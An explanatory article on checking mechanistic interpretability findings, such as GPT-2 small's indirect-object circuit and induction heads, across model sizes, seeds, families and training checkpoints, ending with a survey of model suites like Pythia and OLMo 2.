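# Checking interpretability findings across model sizes and training checkpoints

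## Why a finding in one model needs checking in others

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying which internal parts the behaviour depends on, what each part computes, and how results pass from one part to the next. The work is slow, and researchers usually do it on a single network at the end of its training. They need further experiments to find out whether their explanation holds for any other network.

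The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Some openly available models have a thousand times as many, and it is unclear what we can infer about them from those 26 heads.

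### The parts of a language model

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers and ends with one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training starts from random parameters. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have scored higher.

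Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies in a mixture of their information, drawn mostly from the tokens with high weights. An MLP transforms the information at one position at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), MLPs often retrieve stored facts. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later components read. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

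A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John includes just under a fifth of the model's 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12).

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The task is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object in the sentence. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average across 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

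Wang and colleagues then used ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see how the model's behaviour changes. Setting the output to zero, the crudest form of ablation, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on that output staying near its usual average. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. This preserves the information that some name stood at that position but removes the information about which name it was.

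A related technique, activation patching, runs the model on one sentence while replacing a component's output with the value the same component produced on another. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain that the technique is attractive because the component only takes values it would really take. Wang and colleagues introduced a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one head sends along a chosen route to a later component. They first looked for the heads that directly affected the logits, then for the heads that affected those, and so worked back towards the input.

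They recovered a procedure that a person could follow: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads, which rely on Previous Token Heads, produce the same signal in a different way. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of three Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads push against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Surprisingly, when the researchers ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight Backup Name Mover Heads took over their role.

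The circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, is 87%. That is high, but the circuit does not fully explain even the model it describes. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave as differently as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

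Some of the circuit may also be a side effect of how OpenAI trained the model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. If they are right, a model trained without dropout might have no such heads. They also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, with mixed results. As in the smaller model, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of these did not attend to the two names at all, which suggests they do something more complicated than name moving.

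Like circuits, findings from probes and sparse autoencoders need checking in other models. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. It shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large learned list. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually fit each tool to a single model's activations. To check a finding in a second model, they have to fit a new probe or autoencoder and then argue that what it picks out corresponds to what the old one did.

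### Induction heads

The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit belong to a type that researchers have found in many models. Suppose a text contains the tokens *fox, lamp, river* and later *fox* again. An induction head makes *lamp* more likely to come next. In the usual notation the pattern is [A][B]…[A] → [B], and it takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at the position of *lamp* copies in the information that the preceding token was *fox*.
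2. In a later layer, the induction head working at the second *fox* finds the position that carries this information, attends to it, and raises the logit of *lamp*.

One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that *lamp* and the second *fox* have no information in common at the start, so they can't be matched until an earlier layer supplies some.

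Researchers can look for these heads with a functional test, which scores how well a component does a defined job. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the usual one. The model reads a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. At each token in the repeat, the test measures a head's attention to the token that came next the first time. The head's score is the average over 1,000 random strings. Because the tokens are random, grammar and meaning can't help. The test isn't tied to a particular layer or head number, so it applies to a transformer of any size.

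*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) provided the early evidence that induction heads are important. In attention-only models of two and three layers, these heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, and ablating them reduced that ability. However, the paper describes its definition of induction heads as "a bit vague", since the term covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. This vagueness does little harm within one model, but when comparing models, two researchers could apply different tests and disagree about whether the heads are there.

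Finding an induction head also doesn't establish what a model uses it for. Induction heads can predict the next token of a repeated string, but in the GPT-2 circuit their output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John", and the S-Inhibition Heads pass that pointer on.

### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that findings will carry over between models is called universality. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed, as one of three deliberately speculative claims, that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They studied image models and called their evidence anecdotal. In four models with different designs, they had found curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse patterns. They left open whether these simple visual features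 were typical or exceptional.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" discusses what would follow if universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form across models, were false. Interpretability research would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The paper compares this to biology, where researchers would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. It also allows for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

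Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong from weak universality. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality holds that models share only underlying principles, which each model implements in its own somewhat arbitrary way. To test which is true, they trained small networks on tasks such as finding the single reshuffling of five objects that has the same effect as doing two given reshufflings in turn. Mathematicians can write each reshuffling as a matrix, so that doing one after another becomes matrix multiplication. The few basic ways to do this are called irreducible representations.

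The networks had learned this method. They turned the inputs into matrices, multiplied the matrices and read off the answer. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, two items from the list explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. But networks trained with other seeds learned different items, or a different number of them, and in a different order. A researcher who studied only one network would have correctly identified the algorithm they all used but been wrong about the details of many of the others. Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong evidence for the weak hypothesis and against the strong one.

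The same division appears in larger models. Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. They see less support for strong universality, since much of it comes from similarity measures that recent work has found fragile. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code and found that they develop circuitry for largely the same concepts, but that the processing happens at different depths and the circuits build up differently across layers.

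Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, reached a similar result with 67 open models of up to 117 billion parameters, a thousand times the size of GPT-2 small. They added up the attention each token in a document receives from all of a model's heads. A typical model's ranking of tokens by this total correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. They also measured how each model divides its attention among its heads, grouped by depth. Within a model, this division was almost identical for the two halves of the documents (0.99), but it correlated at only 0.37 between models of different architectures. Total attention is much coarser than a circuit, so the high correlation between token rankings does not show that circuits transfer. Still, these results suggest that "the model detects the repeated name and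 suppresses it" is more likely to hold in other models than a claim about which head in which layer does the suppressing.

### How few kinds of model the evidence comes from

There is less direct evidence on circuits than the number of papers suggests. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the vast majority of the research has dealt with three broad types of model: convolutional image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. They call it a somewhat open question how far the findings generalise. They also distinguish between whether methods transfer and whether conclusions do. Some techniques developed on transformers also work on state-space models, a rival architecture, but this does not show that they find the same mechanism there.

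GPT-2 small is especially hard to generalise from. Mueller and colleagues warn that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. In their tests, it answered 92% of the indirect object sentences correctly but none of the addition problems, so it has no working addition mechanism to compare with that of Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters and answered 96% of those problems correctly. The larger model did worse on the indirect object task, at 71%. This may be partly because the scoring takes only the model's most likely continuation, so a sensible phrase other than the name would count as an error.

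### Four ways a second model can differ

"Another model" can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) identifies a particular model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Distinguishing size, amount of training, seed and family is useful in practice, because a change in each can make a finding fail in a different way and needs a separate check.

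A larger model has more layers and attention heads. It may use several heads for what one head does in a small model, or solve the task by a different method. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on models that differ in size but in as little else as possible. Suites such as Pythia were built to provide such models.

A finding can depend on how much training a model has had, because mechanisms appear at particular points in training. In Pythia models, which train for 143,000 steps, Trott found that heads attending to the immediately preceding token emerged at around step 1,000. Someone who analyzed only an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at a given point in training, would have concluded that these models have no such heads. Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints from one training run guards against this error. Because model size stays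 fixed within a run, it also avoids confusing the effects of training with those of size, as could happen when comparing a large model early in its training with a small one at the end.

The seed is the random number that sets a run's starting weights and, in some suites, the order of its data. Before training, nothing distinguishes one head from another in the same layer, so, as Trott notes, there is no reason to expect the same head to do a given job in runs with different seeds. A new seed may also change more than which head does the job. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, whose circuits should not be read as an account of the disease until they have reappeared in several runs with different seeds. Testing whether they reappear requires retraining, which is expensive for a large model.

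Models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe form a family. Moving to another family changes the data and usually the architecture. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with the similarly sized Pythia-160M. It groups tasks by how similar their underlying computations are, and the groups were nearly the same in both models. Only one task changed groups, and indirect object identification was in a group by itself in both. But the attention heads used for every kind of task were in early layers in GPT-2 small and in middle to late layers in Pythia-160M. A finding can be checked by repeating the analysis on other developers' models. If it fails there, the comparison alone cannot identify the cause, because so much differs at once.

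Wang and colleagues defended their close study of one small model by comparing it to the model organisms of biology, species whose study yields discoveries that also apply to other species. Drug developers rely on the same kind of inference from mice to patients, and they try to strengthen it by testing in more than one species and by giving animals human genes, cells or tissue. Interpretability researchers can likewise repeat an analysis in several models and build small models that resemble large ones in the respect under study.

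## Stating the claim so that another model can confirm or refute it

Researchers often describe a circuit by layer and head number, as in "head 6 in layer 4 attends to the previous token". This helps anyone studying the same network but predicts nothing about another one. The heads in a layer share a residual stream, so swapping the numbers of two heads, along with their parameters, wouldn't change the network's behavior. Layer numbers are more meaningful, since a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, but they don't translate directly between models of different depths. Layer 4 is two-thirds of the way through a six-layer model and a sixth of the way through a 24-layer one.

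Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M are "noun phrase heads", which track the adjectives attached to each noun. Even if the finding is correct, different heads could perform this function after the model is retrained with another seed, so the researcher has to decide which aspects of the finding should recur.

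### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five answers, which he calls axes of correspondence. The idea comes from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical and researchers match cells across brains by gene expression, connections or the timing of their activity. The table applies Trott's axes to induction heads.

| Axis | What has to match | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Every model tested has a head that passes the repeated-string test |
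| Developmental | When it appears in training | These heads appear after the model has read about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | These heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Each of these heads depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | Its place in the space of possible weights or activations | The weights of these heads fall in the same region in every model |

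Trott judges that induction heads correspond across models on the first four axes, but knows of no test of the fifth. A mechanism can match on one axis and not on another. In Trott's own experiment, previous-token heads appeared at similar points in training but at less consistent depths.

Trott calls function probably the only strictly necessary axis, partly agreeing with the view that two heads that do the same job are the same mechanism wherever and whenever they appear. The other axes are still informative, because a difference in timing may be traceable to a difference in size or data, and because agreement on several axes makes a coincidental match less likely.

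*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different measured quantities and interventions, which makes their results hard to compare. To be testable, a functional claim therefore needs a named test and a passing score as well as a named axis, with the test and score preferably chosen before anyone looks at the second model.

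### The indirect object finding at four strengths

Wang and colleagues' result in GPT-2 small could support any of these claims about another model:

1. The model prefers the right name.
2. It has the same types of head, including Duplicate Token Heads, S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers.
3. Those heads pass information to one another in the same order.
4. The circuit takes up the same share of the model's heads, just under a fifth.

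A finding carries over to a new model if the claim is true there at the strength researchers stated it. The same experiment can therefore confirm a weaker claim and refute a stronger one.

An average logit difference of zero or less would refute claim 1. The choice of score matters because a model can prefer the right name to the wrong one and still rank another word first. Testing claim 1 also serves as the competence check, which tests whether a model can do the task before anyone looks for the mechanism. If the model fails, as GPT-2 small did at addition, claims about how capable models do the task remain untested.

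Claim 2 requires a functional test for each type of head. A Name Mover, for example, should attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name it attends to. The claim fails if no head passes, or if the heads that pass contribute nothing to the task, since a model might copy names for other purposes. Backup heads make the second outcome hard to establish. Someone who ablated the Name Movers in GPT-2 small without knowing about the backups could have concluded that the Name Movers were irrelevant. Measuring what each head adds directly to the logits avoids this mistake.

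Path patching can test claim 3 by replacing only what the Duplicate Token Heads send to the S-Inhibition Heads. If this barely changes the logit difference, but replacing the Duplicate Token Heads' whole output lowers it a lot, the signal must be taking another route. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) summarise earlier work in which Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, while Tigges and colleagues found a circuit that was consistent across Pythia sizes but different from GPT-2's. These results suggest that claim 3 holds in GPT-2 medium but not in the Pythia family.

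Claim 4 can hold without claim 3, because two circuits could take up the same share of their models but be wired quite differently. If claim 4 is true, the circuit in Pythia-410M should contain about 69 of the model's 384 heads. If 26 heads were enough to match the original circuit's faithfulness, claim 4 would be false. Faithfulness has to stay fixed in this comparison, since a researcher can always get a smaller circuit by accepting a less faithful one.

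Shares can also change simply because developers divided the models into different numbers of layers and heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits' share of the possible connections between components fell from 30.9% in Pythia-70M to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B, even though the number of connections they used rose from about 400 to about 2,300. Pythia-1B's circuits used 9.1%, twice the share in the smaller Pythia-410M, largely because Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads and so only an eighth as many possible connections.

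### One task, several solutions

Claim 1 can be true while claims 2 and 3 are false, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine reshufflings of five objects. They report that all the networks multiplied matrices, but not all used the same representations. Across 50 seeds, the most common were the "sign" representation, which records only whether a reshuffling takes an odd or even number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Whether the networks share one mechanism or have several depends on whether the claim specifies only the method or also the representation.

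Other researchers then disputed even the shared description. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same setup and reported no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. It proposed instead that neurons sort reshufflings into classes called cosets, such as all the reshufflings that move a particular object to a particular place. The network can combine many neurons to rule out classes until one answer stands out.

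In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller explanation and tested it on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each network, they used the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is only possible if the weights closely match what the explanation predicts. The calculation took about a third as long as trying every input.

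The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks but zero for about half. A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may be too pessimistic. However, when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did depart from the proposed structure. The more exact account was better where it applied, but it applied to fewer networks than the two older, looser descriptions, which fitted all the networks the researchers examined.

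Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions from the coset work on a network that they knew could not be using the coset method, and the results changed in the same direction as before. An ablation that gives the expected result in a second model can therefore show that the mechanism is the same only if the rival explanations predict a different result.

### Several circuits, one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to see two different circuits and conclude that there are two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how easily this could happen. In their task, a model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

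An algorithm called ACDC found the circuits by testing each connection between components and removing it if doing so changed the output by less than a set amount. It produced 75 circuits from three runs per condition, on fresh examples, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits looked specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The differences were small (0.385 against 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B) but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

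Tests of what the circuits do gave a different picture:

- The researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% (Pythia-70M) to 97% (Pythia-1.4B) as much as on their own.
- In the models above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
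- In those same models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last word with the state from a sequence in another band. The output switched to the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time.

Much of the variation came from the extraction itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band, but each circuit worked about equally well on the examples from the other runs. When several routes through a network work well enough, small differences between examples can determine which one ACDC keeps.

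To check that these tests don't always find circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms: copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

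The evidence for a single mechanism is strong, though circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The pattern did not carry over to a second task, subject-verb agreement, where circuits again differed but mostly transferred. The study did not test for specialisation at particular word positions or inside components.

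Finding shared components can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same attention head keeps its general role in the indirect object task but carries different internal signals when the prompt's wording changes.

Each of these transfer tests took place within a single model. A researcher can run Pythia-410M with a circuit found on rare words and measure how well the model handles common ones. But a connection in Pythia-410M has no designated counterpart in Pythia-1.4B, so researchers can't move a circuit directly from one to the other. Comparing circuits across models requires some other measure of sameness.

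### Measuring whether two mechanisms are the same

Counting shared components is the simplest measure, but it makes sense only when two models have the same layout, and even then it can be badly misleading. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs, one of which was trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The lists had an average overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the two versions largely share a circuit.

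However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number, which put the same low-numbered heads on both lists. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so most of the apparent agreement had come from the arbitrary numbering of heads. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted the circuit, how they scored components and broke ties, and how much overlap would arise by chance.

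The size of a circuit's units also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task, so finding those blocks in two models' circuits is weak evidence that the models share a mechanism for any particular task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A sensible control is to check that the indirect object circuits in two models resemble each other more than they resemble the circuit for an unrelated task.

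Sun and Toneva tried to avoid matching components. Their measure, Congruity, assumes that altering parts of a model outside its circuit shouldn't change how it does the task. To compare two models, they make variants of each with such alterations, then test whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other with less error. If the two models use the same method, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time.

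Each of *n* rounds includes two comparisons, one starting from each model. A comparison scores 1 if the model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and 0 otherwise. If *s* is the total score, Congruity is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. It is 0 if both models are always closer to their own variants (*s* = 2*n*) and 1 if this happens in half the comparisons (*s* = *n*).

To check the Congruity measure, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two checked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same design had high Congruity. Average Congruity was 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so the measure could also detect partial similarity.

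Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, using 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier finding of one circuit per family. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher who wants to know how Pythia-2.8B does this task could study Pythia-160M instead.

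Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could not explain this, though they suggest that the models' Name Movers may represent names in similar ways. The matches could reflect a real partial resemblance or a fault in the measure, and a single score isn't enough to tell which.

To make the variants, Sun and Toneva used the earlier circuit analyses to identify which components were outside each circuit. The measure therefore still requires finding a circuit in the larger model. Models in a family also have similar architectures and training data, which might make their activations alike even if they did the task differently. The hand-built networks do not rule this out, because they were not trained on a shared body of text.

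*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns an alignment between the circuits of two language models. This alignment could in principle show which parts of the circuits correspond, whereas Congruity gives only an overall result.

### Whether automated tools make generalization unnecessary

Trott gives two reasons to study which models share mechanisms, even if software can find a circuit in any model and researchers could analyse each new one instead of predicting what it contains. First, a theory of which models share mechanisms is itself a goal of the research, since it would express what makes two models alike. Second, automated tools would produce circuit descriptions for a vast number of models, and researchers would need some common vocabulary to compare them.

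The results on ACDC support the second reply. Three runs of an automated tool on one model and one task returned three different circuits, and researchers needed transfer tests to show that the differences were unimportant. More automation would produce more such differences to interpret. Compute is also still a constraint. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* notes that most direct circuit discovery has involved models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tools that use less compute would weaken the argument from compute, but researchers would still need a way to tell whether two circuits are the same.

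Trott considers a more basic objection, that interpretability might aim only to describe individual models. Generalization then wouldn't matter, and a list of attention head numbers would be a complete result. Trott replies that researchers do seem to want general conclusions, as their interest in universal circuits shows.

The hardest objection to answer is that most developers do not release checkpoints or models trained with other seeds, and the models they do release reflect commercial and research priorities, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott accepts this and points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as partial solutions. The models a researcher needs also depend on the claim. Testing a claim about when a head appears requires checkpoints, but finished models are enough to test a claim about its depth or connections.

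## Choosing the model suite and the checkpoints

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia to provide a range of model sizes and a record of each model's training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe it as the only public suite at the time with models that spanned several orders of magnitude in size, were all trained on the same data in the same order, and had training data and intermediate checkpoints that anyone could download.

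### Pythia

The original Pythia suite has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Every model trains for 143,000 steps, or 299.9 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, ten at doubling intervals (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), and one every 1,000 steps after that. A tool released with the models reconstructs the contents of every batch. If a head appears in Pythia-410M between steps 3,000 and 4,000, a researcher can look up the text the model was trained on in that interval, which is the same text Pythia-12B was trained on during those steps.

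The schedule is sparsest around step 1,000, where many researchers would like the most checkpoints. Previous-token heads emerge around then, but the only checkpoints saved nearby are steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

The training text is the Pile, a mostly English collection of 334 billion tokens. EleutherAI also trained a second set of the eight original models on a 207-billion-token version without near-duplicate documents. These "deduped" models begin a second pass through their data at about step 99,000. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the standard models because the deduped ones did worse on their copying task. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* model card, the group retrained the whole suite to fix inconsistent training settings, and the earlier models are still online under the label "v0". Anyone who repeats an early Pythia result should check which version it came from.

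### Suites with several seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more models for *PolyPythias*, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size, each with the usual 154 checkpoints. They stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes both what the sequences contain and their order. To separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights, researchers can use six further models, each with 160 million parameters, listed in EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card. Three vary only the data order, and the other three vary only the starting weights.

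Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M PolyPythias model need care because their training loss spiked and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the seed-3 runs at five sizes, so its largest model is one of these outliers, and a trend that depends on that model could reflect an unstable run. The paper also tested a separate group of small models, Pico-LM, so its broader conclusions depend less on one run.

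Older multi-seed suites are still useful for particular questions. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. OpenAI released only finished GPT-2 models, so these runs are the natural choice for testing whether the indirect object circuit reappears under another seed. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

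### OLMo and other suites with checkpoints

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has larger models trained on much more data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens respectively. There is also a 1B model. The data, code and logs are public, and Ai2 provides checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The 7B model has one as early as step 150, after about 0.6 billion tokens.

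OLMo 2 holds fewer things constant across model sizes than Pythia does. Each training step covers 4.2 million tokens for the 7B model and twice that for the 13B and 32B models. The peak learning rate, which affects how far each step can move the parameters, triples from 7B to 13B and then falls by a third at 32B. The 32B model also uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values.

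The finished OLMo 2 models raise a different problem because none of them is a checkpoint from a single training run. After the main stage of training, Ai2 trained the models on higher-quality text and synthetic mathematics in a shorter stage called mid-training. It ran this stage three times for the 7B model and four times for the others, then averaged the resulting weights. If a head in a released model behaves differently from the same head at the end of the main stage, the cause could be the new data or the averaging. Ai2 also released the separate mid-training runs, so researchers can avoid this ambiguity by following one of them.

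The OLMo 2 1B model has a dense set of checkpoints from the first part of training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used all 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* model card, they come from a rerun that began from the official step-0 weights and may differ slightly from the original run, because large-scale training is not fully deterministic. The original run also has checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can measure how much the two runs differ at those steps. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* model card lists step 140,000 of the original run at 294 billion tokens, which is 2.1 million tokens a step. Pythia uses the same number of tokens per step, so step numbers can be compared directly between OLMo 2 1B and Pythia.

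OLMo 3 is newer, but it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. The main stage of the 7B model runs from step 0 to step 1,413,814, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also uses checkpoints from two later stages.

OLMoE shares its main training data with OLMo 2 but is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. It is better suited to testing whether a finding holds in a different architecture than to extending a comparison across model sizes.

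The LLM360 project released two 7B models with checkpoints, Amber and Crystal. Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, so the pair is useful for studying the effects of training data. Amber's checkpoints are numbered by index instead of training step, and the reported range varies. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists them as 0 to 359, while *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses number 410, at 1.3 trillion tokens. It is safest to confirm the token count before placing an Amber checkpoint on a timeline.

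Hugging Face's SmolLM2 comes in three sizes, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on roughly 2, 4 and 11 trillion tokens respectively. Its successor, SmolLM3, has a single 3B model with a checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. Induction heads form after about 2.5 billion tokens, so the first trained SmolLM3 checkpoint comes far too late to show them forming. The first checkpoint of TinyLlama, another small open model, is also far too late, at 10 billion tokens.

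*Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with openly available training data and major intermediate checkpoints, including a set for each stage of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It has two final models rather than a range of sizes. He et al. (October 2026) considered nine other checkpoint suites but still chose Pythia as their controlled family, and used OLMo 2 as the check on a different architecture.

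### Families with many sizes but no checkpoints

Alibaba's Qwen3 has six dense models (without a router) from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but no public intermediate checkpoints. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), all six were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba released base models (from before post-training) only up to 14B, so adding the 32B model to a comparison of base models changes the training as well as the size.

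Google's Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main attraction for interpretability is Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google has fitted to models across the family. Researchers don't have to fit their own at every size, but they still have to match features between models. Google trained the Gemma 3 models partly to imitate a larger model's predictions, so a similarity between two sizes could come from the shared teacher.

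| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Earliest checkpoints | Runs per size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B (ten sizes) | 300B each | Steps 0 and 1 | 1 | Public, exact order known |
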